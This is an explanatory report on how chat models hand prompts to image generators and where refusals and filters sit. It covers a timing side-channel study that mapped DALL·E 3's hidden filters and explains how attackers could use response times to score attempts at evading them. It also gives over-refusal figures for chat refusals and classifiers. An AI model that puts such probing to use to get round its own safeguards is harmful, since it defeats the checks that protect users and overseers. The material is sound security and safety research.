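# Safety gaps between a chat model and the image generator it prompts

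## How a chat model and an image generator work together

A chatbot that makes pictures usually combines two AI models. The chat model is the language model that talks with the user and decides whether to make a picture. The image model generates the picture from a written prompt and sometimes uploaded pictures. The two look like a single assistant to users, but the chat model often rewrites what they typed into its own prompt for the image model. The handoff is the point where the prompt passes from the chat model to the image model.

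Companies put safeguards at several points along this path. The chat model can refuse, and separate filters can check the prompt and the finished picture. The chat model can take a long conversation into account when deciding whether to refuse, but a filter that checks the finished picture may have little more than the image itself.

### One request, October 2023

OpenAI added its image model DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023. When a user typed a request such as "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline", the chat model, GPT-4, read it along with the earlier conversation and wrote its own prompt. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company had tuned GPT-4 to turn vague requests into detailed prompts. GPT-4 sent the prompt directly to DALL·E 3 in a tool call, a structured message that starts the image generator. DALL·E 3 received nothing else from the conversation,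 and ChatGPT displayed the resulting picture unless a filter stopped it.

Microsoft offered DALL·E 3 to developers through its Azure cloud service, where a language model also rewrote every request, even though no chat was involved. Microsoft's developer guide, *Prompt transformation*, shows the six-word Seattle request alongside the 86-word prompt that replaced it.

| | The request | The rewritten prompt |
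|---|---|---|
| Medium | Watercolor painting | A "soft and vivid" watercolor |
| Subject | The Seattle skyline | The skyline, with the Space Needle standing out among scattered high-rises |
| Time of day | Nothing | Sunset, with warm light over the city |
| Surroundings | Nothing | Green parks, Puget Sound, and a snowy Mount Rainier in the distance |
| Effect | Nothing | Light and shadow that give the scene depth |

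The user had not asked for a sunset or a mountain. Most people would probably welcome both, but someone who wanted a grey morning would have to say so. The chat model could also expand the same six words differently on the next try, since language models vary their output.

The chat model pads prompts this way because DALL·E 3 was trained on long captions. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues blamed the weak prompt-following of earlier image models on the captions in their training data. Captions from the web tend to leave out backgrounds, positions and colors, and some have little to do with the picture. The researchers therefore built a captioning model that wrote long descriptions, and trained DALL·E 3 on 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones. The model does best on prompts that resemble its training captions, but people seldom type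 such prompts, so the team had GPT-4 expand the short ones. On DrawBench, a set of deliberately awkward test prompts, an automated judge marked 70.4% of DALL·E 3's images correct with the short prompts and 81.0% with the expanded ones. The older DALL·E 2 gained much less, from 49.0% to 52.4%.

An image model that takes only a prompt has no record of the chat, so the prompt has to include whatever still matters from earlier messages. In one worked example from the instructions that Betker and colleagues gave GPT-4, a request for a man holding a sword becomes a prompt for a pale figure in a dark forest, with a blade that glows blue. The user then asks to make the light red, and the sample answer describes the whole scene again with red in place of blue. If the user wanted a new picture instead, GPT-4 was to ignore the earlier conversation. ChatGPT's own instructions may have differed from these.

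### From words to a picture

An image model cannot process letters directly, so a text encoder, itself a kind of language model, splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into long lists of numbers called embeddings. The encoder is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar embeddings, so the embedding for "sofa" is close to the one for "couch" and far from the one for "volcano".

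Some encoders place pictures and text in the same space of numbers, which makes it possible to measure how well a picture fits a caption. Betker and colleagues used one of these, CLIP. If z_i is the embedding of the image and z_t that of the text, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

C(z_i, z_t) = (z_i · z_t) / (‖z_i‖ ‖z_t‖)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It is a coarse measure. Its average over 4,096 ordinary captions, multiplied by 100, was 32.0 for DALL·E 3 and 31.4 for DALL·E 2, though the two models differed by more than 20 points on DrawBench's short prompts. The tests used different captions, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the general pattern that embeddings capture the gist of a scene better than its details.

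The research models that led to DALL·E 3 used the text encoder T5 XXL and generated images by diffusion. A diffusion model starts with random noise and uses the prompt's embeddings to remove a little of it at each step, across the whole image at once, until a picture is left. To save computation, these models worked on a compressed version of the image, a 32-by-32 grid for a 256-by-256-pixel picture, and a decoder expanded the result at the end.

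DALL·E 3 often misspelled words inside pictures, and Betker and colleagues suspected that the text encoder, T5, was the cause. T5's tokens represent whole words, so the image model has to produce the letters without receiving them as input.

Autoregressive generation builds an image piece by piece. The model generates each piece based on the prompt and the pieces before it, much as a language model writes a sentence token by token. This makes it easier for one network to handle words and pictures together, which is roughly the approach OpenAI took next.

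### Three arrangements

In 2023, ChatGPT paired a chat model with a separate image model. OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, has a tool that lets any chat model write a prompt for whichever image model the developer has chosen. The chat model receives the finished image's URL and includes it in its reply.

Azure offered DALL·E 3 through an API, an interface that let other companies' programs submit prompts. A language model rewrote each prompt, and the image model drew from the new version. Developers could read the rewritten prompt in the response, but Microsoft notes that they could not turn off or adjust the rewriting. Microsoft retired DALL·E 3 on March 4, 2026, and existing deployments stopped working. It now directs customers to OpenAI's GPT Image models.

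In native image generation, the multimodal model generates the image itself. OpenAI introduced this with GPT-4o in March 2025 and made it the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) advertises that the model can build on the text and images already in the chat, so that a video game character keeps the same appearance through several rounds of changes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the model as autoregressive, unlike the DALL·E series, which uses diffusion.

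Although the model could generate images natively, at least part of the handoff remained. The same addendum describes a chat model that can refuse to trigger image generation, a call to an image generation tool, a filter that checks the prompt after that call, and another that checks the output. It is harder to tell from outside how much of the conversation reached the image generation step.

As of late 2026, the largest makers disclose their designs unevenly. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November, when people were making 4 billion images a week with its products, according to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Its developer documentation names the chat model and the image model separately. In a sample request in OpenAI's tool guide, GPT-6 Astra handles the conversation and automatically revises the prompt, and GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst makes the picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*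 also separates the two models, distinguishing checks that run before a request goes to the image model from checks that run afterwards. The card describes the training data but not the architecture, so it does not show how much of one network the two models share.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a new thinking mode in which the system reasons about a basic prompt and can search the web before it produces an image.

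According to documentation from xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, the chat model decides when to call the image tool, writes the prompt and picks the shape of the picture, and a separate Imagine model draws it. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* describes Google's image models as "built on Gemini", the company's family of chat models. The phrase suggests a native design but doesn't specify what passes between the conversation and the drawing.

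Developers can also send a prompt directly to the image generator, with no chat model to refuse it. xAI recommends its direct route to people who already have the exact prompt they want, and OpenAI's *Image generation* guide recommends one for making a single image from a single prompt.

Companies replace these products quickly, so published tests can cover systems that nobody can use anymore. OpenAI shut down gpt-image-1, an earlier model in its GPT Image series, on October 23, 2026, and DALL·E 3 is no longer available on Azure.

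### What the handoff leaves behind

The prompt a chat model sends to an image generator describes a picture but usually omits why the user wants it. For example, a history teacher might spend half an hour with a chatbot planning a lesson on wartime propaganda, then ask for a poster for the class to analyze. The prompt may well specify the colors, the slogan and the heroic soldier but leave out the lesson. A filter that checks only the prompt would then judge a propaganda poster without the context that it is for a lesson. The omission can also hide a harmful purpose, as when a user tells the chat model they want to frighten a neighbor and then requests an image whose description looks innocent. The chat model could include the purpose in the prompt, but an image model trained on captions of visible things can make little use of it.

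A separate image generator receives only the parts of the earlier conversation that the chat model copies into the prompt, as with the sword and its red light. Native generation should improve the drawing because the model can use the chat as context, but it doesn't automatically improve the filters. In OpenAI's Images 2.5 design, the monitor for the image tool checks all the text and pictures the tool receives, so it can check the earlier conversation only to the extent that the tool call includes it.

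A rewritten prompt can subtly change the meaning of a request even when it looks faithful. OpenAI's tool guide gives the example of a request for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf", which does not make clear who wears the scarf. The rewritten prompt gives it to the otter, and adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is heartwarming. Giving the scarf to the otter is a sensible guess, but the image model receives it as a plain instruction. Early versions of DALL·E 3's rewriting strayed further from users' requests. OpenAI found that it sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human traits to things that were not human, and warned that automatic rewriting may change what a prompt means.

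The image model also loses some of the detail in the prompt it receives. Betker and colleagues reported that DALL·E 3 was unreliable with phrases like "to the left of" and "underneath", and with the names of particular plant and bird species. They traced both faults to the captioning model, which made the same mistakes in the training data. So even when a chat model words a distinction carefully, the picture may not show it.

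### Recall and over-refusal

Tests of these systems often measure what share of violating images a filter blocks and what share of allowed requests it blocks by mistake. Violating images are those that break the provider's content policy. Suppose an image generator receives 1,000 requests, of which 50 lead to violating images and the other 950 are allowed. A filter that blocks 45 of the 50 violating images and 19 of the 950 allowed requests has rates of 90% and 2%.

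Recall is the share of violating images that the filter catches, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a request that the policy allows, and its rate here is 19 out of 950, or 2%. Those 19 mistakes make up about 30% of the filter's 64 blocks. Neither measure is very informative alone, because a filter that blocked everything would have perfect recall but would also turn away every legitimate user.

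The two measures also cover different parts of the system. The over-refusal measure in OpenAI's GPT-4o addendum covers the whole system, so a needless refusal by the chat model counts as much as a needless block by a filter. Recall in OpenAI's Images 2.0 card covers only violating images that the image model produced in the test, so it leaves out requests that the chat model refused. Suppose the chat model had refused 30 of the 50 bad requests in the example, and the filter had caught 16 of the remaining 20. Recall would fall from 90% to 80%, but the number of violating images that reached users would also fall, from five to four.

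## Where refusals and filters sit

Safeguards in an image system can check four things: the user's message, the prompt that the chat model writes, any images the user uploads, and the finished image. The chat model receives the user's message first and can refuse before it makes a tool call. A prompt filter can run on the user's message, the rewritten prompt, or both. An output filter can run only after the image model has generated an image, so the company has already used the computing power even if the filter blocks the image.

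### OpenAI's safeguards, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI listed five safeguards around DALL·E 3. GPT-4 could refuse to write a prompt. Classifiers, models trained to sort text or pictures into categories, checked the messages between users and ChatGPT. OpenAI also kept blocklists of forbidden text, though its system card does not specify whether they applied to the user's message or to the rewritten prompt. The rewriting removed the names of public figures and made branded objects generic. Image classifiers then checked the picture.

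If the classifier for racy images flagged a picture, the system sent the prompt back to DALL·E 3 with a setting that steered the next attempt away from whatever had triggered the flag. The user could then receive a tamer picture without learning that the first had been flagged.

GPT-4o's image generation let users upload pictures for the model to edit, so OpenAI had a new kind of input to check. It compared uploads with known child sexual abuse material and ran a classifier to find uncatalogued material. Another classifier sorted uploads into those with no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child, because at launch the company did not allow edits to realistic pictures of children. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, this classifier recognized 97% of the photorealistic children, but a fifth of the images it labeled that way belonged in another group. OpenAI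 had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some young-looking adults probably could not edit their own photos.

In the GPT-4o design, the safety monitor, a multimodal reasoning model that OpenAI trained on its content policies, checked only finished pictures. By April 2026, when Images 2.0 came out, the monitor also checked the text and pictures that went into the image tool, and separate classifiers checked each request before that. For Images 2.5, in September, OpenAI used a language model for the early checks and trained the monitor to reason about the intent behind a prompt. It also began to analyze uploaded pictures and prompts together. A photo of a company ID card and an instruction to change one name to another are each harmless and can pass separately, but together they may produce a forged ID.

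| What the safeguard checks | DALL·E 3, October 2023 | GPT-4o, March 2025 | Images 2.0, April 2026 | Images 2.5, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Chat model can refuse; classifiers check messages | Chat model can refuse | Safety classifiers | Policy checks by a language model |
| The prompt sent to the image model | Rewriting removes names and brands; blocklists may apply here or earlier | Text classifiers, after the tool call | Safety monitor | Safety monitor, also trained to reason about intent |
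| Uploaded pictures | None, since DALL·E 3 took only text | Image classifiers, including the checks for abuse material and for children | Safety monitor | Safety monitor; pictures and prompt analyzed together |
| The finished picture | Image classifiers | Abuse-material classifiers and safety monitor | Safety monitor | Safety monitor |

The top row is ambiguous. OpenAI calls the early checks in Images 2.0 and 2.5 "upstream refusals", but neither system card makes clear whether the chat model itself does the refusing. The cards also don't specify whether these checks cover the user's own words or a prompt that the chat model has already rewritten. The later cards are short, so a classifier that OpenAI described in 2025 may still be running even though the 2026 columns omit it. OpenAI's index of system cards, *Deployment safety*, lists a separate card for Images 2.6.

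OpenAI applies a special policy on biological risks to all inputs and outputs of Images 2.0 and 2.5. Automated systems and human reviewers also check conversations later for signs of biological misuse, and the company sometimes suspends accounts. This later review can't stop a particular picture, but it can detect a pattern across many requests that wouldn't look alarming individually.

### Filtering before or after the rewrite

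According to Microsoft's Azure documentation, a language model first revised the developer's prompt and added safety guidance. Azure's content filter then evaluated the prompt and, where applicable, the finished picture. If the filter blocked a request, the developer received the category and severity of the violation. Microsoft does not state outright that the filter evaluated the revised prompt, but the order of the steps implies it.

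It matters whether a filter checks the user's request or the rewritten prompt, because rewriting can remove what the filter is meant to catch. Suppose someone asks for a cartoon of their town's mayor, by name, asleep at a desk. A filter with a blocklist of politicians would stop the original request. The rewritten prompt might describe a gray-haired official asleep at a desk, which the same filter would allow. The user would get a cartoon of nobody in particular, which may disappoint them but is better than an error message if the policy only forbids pictures of real politicians.

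Rewriting can also remove a stated harmful purpose, such as frightening a neighbor, that a filter on the original message could catch. But a filter on the rewritten prompt checks something closer to what the image model will draw, including any details the language model has added. Requests in other languages are also easier to filter after rewriting if that step translates them into English, as DALL·E 3's did.

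A filter that runs after the rewrite is also less predictable. The rewritten wording varies, so the filter may accept a request on one attempt and block it on the next. The user could reasonably conclude that the rules are arbitrary, even though the filter checked two different prompts.

Checking both versions covers more but increases over-refusal, because either check can block a legitimate request by mistake. If each check wrongly blocked 2% of legitimate requests and the mistakes were independent, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because both checks would wrongly flag many of the same words, and the combined rate would be between 2% and 4%.

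Google's image models also combine filters with prompt rewriting. According to Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, safety filters check text prompts, uploaded pictures and generated pictures. *Use prompt rewriter* adds that a language model expands prompts by default in several Imagen versions. Developers can turn off this rewriting, which Azure did not allow with DALL·E 3. Google returns the rewritten prompt only when the original has fewer than 30 words, so someone who writes a longer prompt cannot easily check whether the rewriter added something objectionable.

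Google gives developers a good deal of information about blocks. With Imagen, an error about the prompt means an input filter blocked it, and a batch with fewer pictures than requested means an output filter removed some. Google's Gemini image models return separate signals for blocked prompts and blocked pictures, along with support codes that identify the category of harm. Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* explains that developers can also choose Imagen's level of filtering and request safety scores for both input and output.

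### Working out the order from response times

OpenAI published less about the order of DALL·E 3's filters, but outsiders could measure how long the system took to answer. Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025) used those times in *Exposing the Guardrails* to work out where the filters sat. Rewriting a prompt takes a few seconds and drawing a picture takes longer, so a rejection that arrives almost at once must have come before the drawing, while one that arrives as late as a finished picture probably came after it. Security researchers call this a timing side channel, meaning that a system's response time reveals information that its answer does not.

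The three researchers, from New York University and its Abu Dhabi campus, first checked whether OpenAI had carried over the filters of the older DALL·E 2 to DALL·E 3. They sent both systems the same 84 prompts, all designed to test the safeguards. The systems agreed on 65, DALL·E 2 alone rejected eight, and DALL·E 3 alone rejected 11. DALL·E 3 might have accepted the eight because rewriting had made them milder before they reached its filter. To test this, the researchers took 100 of the worst-scoring rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted and gave them directly to DALL·E 2. It rejected 23, so the two systems' filters did differ.

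The researchers then tested the timing method on DALL·E 2. They chose 25 words and names that it always rejected and compared each with an altered spelling. DALL·E 2 rejected the exact words within a quarter of a second. It took longer to reject the altered ones, and the times varied much more. That fits a quick blocklist followed by a slower check that does not depend on spelling.

Villa and colleagues sent DALL·E 3 prompts in 27 languages through OpenAI's API and timed 3,329 requests. The fastest rejection took 1.07 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2. This delay suggested that a language model was rewriting the prompt before any filter rejected it, though an unusually slow early filter would cause the same delay. Identical prompts sometimes failed on one attempt and succeeded on another, which also fits a filter that reads a newly rewritten prompt each time. Most rejections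 came within five seconds, but a small group came at around 12.5 seconds, slightly later than the most common time for a successful picture. This later group suggested a filter on finished images.

ChatGPT allowed a more precise measurement because it sent the user's browser data that it didn't display. As GPT-4o wrote the prompt for DALL·E 3, the browser received the text piece by piece, then a marker when the prompt was complete. This let Villa and colleagues time the rewriting and the drawing separately. They did 362 runs with harmless captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and found that a threshold of 4.8 seconds separated the two stages. Drawing took longer than that, and all but five of the rewriting times were shorter.

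They then collected 40 errors from DALL·E 3 and compared their timing with the threshold. Errors that mentioned the content policy or too many requests generally came early. Errors that mentioned only an "issue" in generating images always came after 4.8 seconds. The researchers concluded that the policy errors came from a text filter and the "issue" errors from a filter that rejected finished pictures.

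From all this they drew a map with four filters:

1. The language model that rewrites the prompt can refuse to do so. This filter reads the user's words and exists only in DALL·E 3.
2. A text filter checks the prompt, perhaps with a blocklist or a classifier. In DALL·E 2 it reads the user's words, and in DALL·E 3 it reads the rewritten prompt.
3. An embedding filter compares the prompt's embedding with those of known harmful ideas, and rejects prompts that are too similar.
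4. An image filter checks the finished picture, possibly along with the prompt, and may include facial recognition for public figures.

The evidence for these four is uneven. Timing is strong evidence for at least one check before the image is generated and reasonable evidence for another afterwards. It can't reliably show whether an early rejection came from a refusal, a text filter or an embedding filter, because all three might happen within the same few seconds. Villa and colleagues filled in those details from earlier research, OpenAI's system cards and their other experiments, and they acknowledge that they had no access to the system's internals. For DALL·E 3, the evidence is weakest for the embedding filter. Villa and colleagues assumed that it used CLIP embeddings, as in DALL·E 2, but Betker and colleagues had described T5 as the text encoder in the research behind DALL·E 3.

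A late error about an "issue" could also be an ordinary technical failure during drawing, and timing alone cannot distinguish a crash from a block. OpenAI also redraws racy pictures, so some pictures that an output filter caught would have ended up among the slow successes instead of the errors. The small rise near 12.5 seconds is therefore a poor guide to how often the output filter acted.

Response times also do not show how well a filter works or what rule it applies. They depend on the chat model, the server load and the product's design at the time, so the 4.8-second threshold applies only to ChatGPT with GPT-4o and DALL·E 3 in 2024. Still, the general order matches the one OpenAI later documented for GPT-4o.

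### The Moderation API discrepancy

The same study found an apparent conflict with OpenAI's own account. OpenAI's Moderation API, a separate service for developers, scores text for 11 kinds of harm and flags it if the scores are high enough. In the DALL·E 3 system card, OpenAI said it applied "classifiers such as our existing Moderation API" to messages between users and ChatGPT, and that violating prompts would result in a refusal. If DALL·E 3 had rejected everything the Moderation API flagged, no flagged prompt should have produced a picture.

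Villa and colleagues ran all 3,402 of their test prompts through both services. The set consisted of 42 basic prompts in 27 languages, each with three lead-ins.

| | Moderation API flagged the prompt | Moderation API did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 accepted | 19 | 1,731 |
| DALL·E 3 rejected | 344 | 1,308 |
| Share rejected | 94.8% | 43.0% |

DALL·E 3 accepted 19 prompts that the Moderation API had flagged. These prompts might have passed because the check took place after rewriting had made their wording milder, so the researchers also tested the rewritten versions of the 1,750 prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted. The Moderation API flagged 11 of these versions, although DALL·E 3 had generated images from them. The researchers concluded that the Moderation API did not appear to influence DALL·E 3's rejections.

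Their counterexamples rule out a design in which every flag leads to a block, whether before or after rewriting, but not a looser connection. DALL·E 3 rejected 95% of the flagged prompts and only 43% of the others, as one would expect if it used the same kind of scores as the Moderation API with a higher threshold. For example, if the Moderation API flagged text at a score of 0.5 and DALL·E 3 blocked it at 0.7, a prompt that scored 0.6 would be flagged but not blocked, making it a counterexample. The gap doesn't prove that DALL·E 3 used the Moderation API, since two independent filters would both tend to reject the most obviously harmful requests.

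Differences between the products may also explain the discrepancy. OpenAI's statement concerned ChatGPT, while the large batch of test prompts went through the developer API, where there was no conversation between ChatGPT and a user to check. According to the system card, the two routes had different safeguards in some cases. The card's phrase "such as" the Moderation API could also refer to a related classifier with its own training and thresholds. OpenAI could have changed its filters between the card's publication in October 2023 and the tests in 2024.

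The difference between products seems the most likely explanation, because OpenAI's document supports it. Sending flagged prompts through ChatGPT with the conversation intact would more closely test what the system card describes. Even then, a prompt that got through would show only that it was not blocked at the public threshold. Outsiders would need the internal scores to know whether the classifier had run.

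### What a rejection reveals

Knowing the order of the filters helps attackers distinguish failed attempts by how far each one got. If the response time reveals that a request passed the text filter and failed at the image filter, the attacker knows which filter is left and can use the timing to score further attempts. Hiding this information would also make it harder for a legitimate developer to fix a harmless prompt that was blocked.

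ChatGPT's browser traffic was the most direct leak, since it included the rewritten prompt, the time each stage took and the errors DALL·E 3 returned. Villa and colleagues recommend sending the browser only what the interface needs. They also suggest removing the rewritten prompt from the chat model's context after the image model has used it, because users can sometimes get a chat model to repeat text meant to stay secret. The system could restore the prompt when the user asked for a variation of the picture.

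Hiding the timing is harder. Adding a random delay to each rejection does not help much, because someone who repeats a request often enough can still compare the fastest responses from each filter. The researchers propose making rejections take as long as successes. When a filter rejects a request, the system picks a time at random from the distribution of successful response times and sends the rejection once that much time has passed since the request.

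To do this, a company needs a good model of how long successes take. Villa and colleagues fitted standard probability curves to their measurements and checked them with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the measured cumulative distribution F_n and the fitted one F:

D = max |F_n(t) − F(t)|

For DALL·E 3, a gamma distribution fitted well both through the API (D = 0.045) and in ChatGPT (D = 0.063). This distribution can describe the total time of several random stages in sequence, which suits a system that rewrites a prompt and then draws a picture.

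The method should work well for early rejections. If a text filter stops a request after three seconds and successful pictures take around 12, the system has plenty of time to delay the rejection. An output filter, though, may act after the chosen time has passed. The system sends the rejection at the chosen time or when the filter acts, whichever is later, so blocks on finished pictures would still be a little slow on average. A company could close that gap by delaying some successful pictures as well, but then every user would wait longer.

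They also propose remembering rejected inputs for a limited time and rejecting repeats immediately. This stops people from averaging many measurements of the same request, and it saves computing power. The memory has to expire because some rejections are mistakes. They recommend using the same filters on old and new models, so that nobody can learn about one system by comparing it with the other. Their remaining proposal is to translate requests into a few well-covered languages before checking them. This addresses gaps in the filters but would do little to hide which filter acted.

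Secrecy makes refusals harder for ordinary developers to diagnose. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer had asked the gpt-image-2 API for six pictures and received only an error about a rejection by "the safety system". The developer could not tell whether the model had drawn unacceptable pictures or the filters were too strict. Support codes like Google's would have settled that, but they also give attackers information that Villa and colleagues had to infer from response times. A compromise would be to tell the user which rule a request seems to have broken while hiding the stage at which the system caught it.

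Villa and colleagues reported the leak in ChatGPT's interface to OpenAI on October 19, 2024. OpenAI's security team acknowledged it three days later, and the researchers shared their paper with the company before publication. They do not report whether OpenAI fixed the leak or adopted any of their proposals.

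## The chat model's refusal and the conversation behind it

The chat model refuses by replying in text without calling the image generator. It is often the only safeguard with access to the whole conversation when it acts.

### How the chat model decides

A language model writes both its replies and its tool calls one token at a time. When someone asks for a picture, the model can begin a tool call, a refusal, or a question such as what the picture is for. Training makes some of these responses more likely than others. OpenAI attributes GPT-4o's refusals to post-training, the stage in which a company teaches a model to follow instructions and policies after it has learned from general data. Refusal is therefore learned but partly random, so the same request can get a refusal on one try and a picture on the next.

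The conversation matters because content policies often depend on purpose. OpenAI's rules for GPT-4o allowed hateful symbols in a critical, educational or neutral context, as long as the image did not clearly praise an extremist agenda. They generally allowed violence in art and fiction but restricted photorealistic gore in some contexts. A history teacher who wants a propaganda poster for a lesson and a recruiter who wants one for a rally could end up with nearly the same prompt. A chat model that has just helped plan the lesson has some basis for telling the two requests apart.

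A test of edited pictures gives a rough idea of how much knowing the request helps in judging a picture. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of an automated judge, built for the study, with those of three human annotators. On 229 malicious edits, judge and humans agreed 93.0% of the time when they had a summary of what the user wanted, and 79.9% when they had only the edited picture. Many edits were small and local, and a slight change to someone's face is hard to classify without knowing what the user asked for. For pictures made from text alone, the summary made almost no difference (92.3% agreement with it, 92.8% without). The experiment covered only single requests, so it can't show how much an earlier conversation would add.

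The chat model's advantage also depends on the user being honest or careless. It cannot check whether someone is a teacher, and a user who is refused once can start again with a more convincing story. OpenAI concedes that only the target would recognize some bullying. A picture of a clown might be a private insult even if nothing in the chat reveals it.

### Whether refusal training for text covers pictures

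Safety training is standard for text, but unsafe training examples that include pictures are much harder to collect. As *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) explains, models that accept pictures therefore tend to get their safety behavior from the language model inside them. Recent tests suggest that this behavior does not carry over reliably, especially when the model answers with a picture.

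*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 6,802 risky scenarios and had three AI models judge the results. One of the judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also tested. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the two commercial systems produced something harmful.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text request, text answer | 6.2% | 36.4% |
| Text request, picture | 26.4% | 44.0% |
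| Edit of one picture | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Combination of two pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Editing over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% |

GPT-5's rate was about four times as high for pictures as for text. The comparison is loose because the text tasks came from 1,226 target descriptions in nine categories of harm, and the picture tasks came from a different 781 in seven. The picture scenarios may have been harder to recognize. The Gemini column also combines two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures. Still, the gap for GPT-5 is large, and the judges' ratings correlated strongly with those of human annotators (0.96).

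Lee and colleagues also separated refusals in which the model declined in words from those in which the system returned an error or nothing at all. On text tasks, GPT-5 mostly refused in words. On picture tasks, both companies' systems refused only by returning an error or nothing. This is consistent with filters alone blocking the picture requests, but it doesn't prove that the chat model's training had failed, because a request that goes straight to an image generator never gives a chat model the chance to decline.

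The researchers also asked each model whether its own output was unsafe and counted how often its answer matched the judges'. For most of the leading models, the answers matched only about 60% of the time. GPT-5 had the lowest risk rating, but its agreement with the judges was also low, so its safer results apparently did not come from being better at recognizing its own unsafe output.

Researchers can measure what happens inside models with published weights. Peng and colleagues studied unified models, which handle both text and pictures in one network. Several were built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model that gave safe answers to 98.1% of malicious text requests. For three of these unified models, the rate was 89.4% (Show-o2), 66.0% (Tar-7B) and 51.4% (Bagel). The extra training had therefore weakened refusals even for text.

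The change shows up in the very first token of the reply. Peng and colleagues gave 630 unsafe text prompts to three of the models and added up the probability of all the first tokens that would open a refusal. The total was 94.2% for the original Qwen model, 17.3% for Tar-7B and less than 0.002% for Bagel. They also measured the entropy of the first token, which is low when the model strongly favors one option and high when it spreads its bets:

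H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each possible token. Entropy rose from 0.097 for Qwen to 0.537 for Tar-7B and 2.880 for Bagel. Qwen, the original model, strongly tended to open with a refusal, a tendency that was almost absent in Bagel.

Training a model to generate images may not be what weakens its refusals, since further training of any kind can do so. Peng and colleagues list only one of the open unified models, Chameleon, as safety-aligned. The others might have kept refusing unsafe requests if their developers had repeated safety training at the end.

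The open models explicitly refused 0% of requests for unsafe pictures. Seven of them produced something harmful for between 15% and 22% of requests, when the judge took the user's intent into account. In the other cases they drew something harmless, perhaps because they couldn't draw what the prompt described. Peng and colleagues attribute the lack of refusals to the models' image pipeline, which makes refusing difficult. In Janus-Pro's standard image mode, for example, software begins the reply with a marker that opens an image, so the model starts drawing without a chance to refuse.

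To refuse a request, a model has to recognize what the user is asking for. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Modal Aphasia*, using pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. They trained Janus-Pro to draw feet in response to a very rare expression, then trained it in text to refuse requests for feet. Averaged over three training runs, the model refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word and 24% of those that used the rare expression. It could still draw feet in the standard image mode. The researchers had updated only the language part of the network, so the model had learned the expression's meaning and the refusal in the same part, yet it usually did not apply the refusal to the expression.

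The researchers planted that association themselves, and refusals varied widely between runs, so the 24% figure can't be applied to a commercial product. An ordinary text model can also fail to refuse when a prompt uses an unfamiliar synonym. But the same team found a related gap in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Its drawings of famous film posters got about 6% of the items on a checklist of details wrong, while its written descriptions of the same posters got 45% wrong. A chat model can apparently draw something that it can't accurately describe, which limits how well it can judge a picture before it is made.

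*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* provides evidence on the other side. A refusal direction is a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with declining a request, and strengthening it makes refusals more likely. The paper reports that directions found with text alone also work on inputs that include pictures, across several models. However, these models answered in text, so the result concerns pictures users upload and is weak evidence about pictures a model draws.

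*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested whether four image-editing systems would allow three types of editing request on safe and unsafe uploaded pictures. It found that the systems did not weigh the text and the picture consistently.

 

Peng and colleagues found a similar imbalance in questions about pictures. One open model, JanusFlow, responded safely to 50.5% of questions when both the text and the picture were unsafe, but to only 19.3% when only the picture was unsafe.

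Much of this matters less when a separate chat model calls the image generator. Refusal training still applies because the chat model is choosing what text to write, either a tool call or a refusal. The weak point is how well the chat model can predict what the picture will contain.

### GPT-4o with and without refusals

In March 2025, OpenAI published a direct measure of how much chat refusals add to the prompt and output filters on GPT-4o's image generation. It tested the system with the filters alone, then with chat refusals as well. The tests used thousands of conversations from human red-teamers, thousands more written by a model to probe each part of the policy, and a set of text prompts that reflected real-world use.

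| Test set | Unsafe results, filters only | Unsafe results, with refusals | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teaming | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Automated red-teaming | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Real-world prompts | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

One way to read the table is to ask how much of what the filters missed the chat model caught. If u_f is the unsafe rate with filters only and u_r is the rate with refusals added, that share is:

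(u_f − u_r) / u_f

It comes to 36% for the human red-teaming, 19% for the automated set and 4% for the real-world prompts.

A similar calculation gives the share of legitimate pictures that the chat model blocked, assuming the over-refusal rate is measured against allowed requests. In the human set, the filters alone would then have let through 94.1% of allowed requests, and the chat model would have refused 8.5% of all allowed requests, which is 9% of those the filters let through. The chat model stopped about a third of the unsafe results that the filters missed and about a tenth of the legitimate pictures they would have delivered, so it could tell the two groups apart, but not very well.

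For the real-world prompts, both effects nearly vanish. Refusals removed 0.3 points of unsafe results and added 0.3 points of over-refusal. OpenAI gives no sample size for this set, and differences that small could be due to chance. OpenAI also drew the examples from across its safety categories, so the 7.1% doesn't measure the share of ordinary pictures that break the rules.

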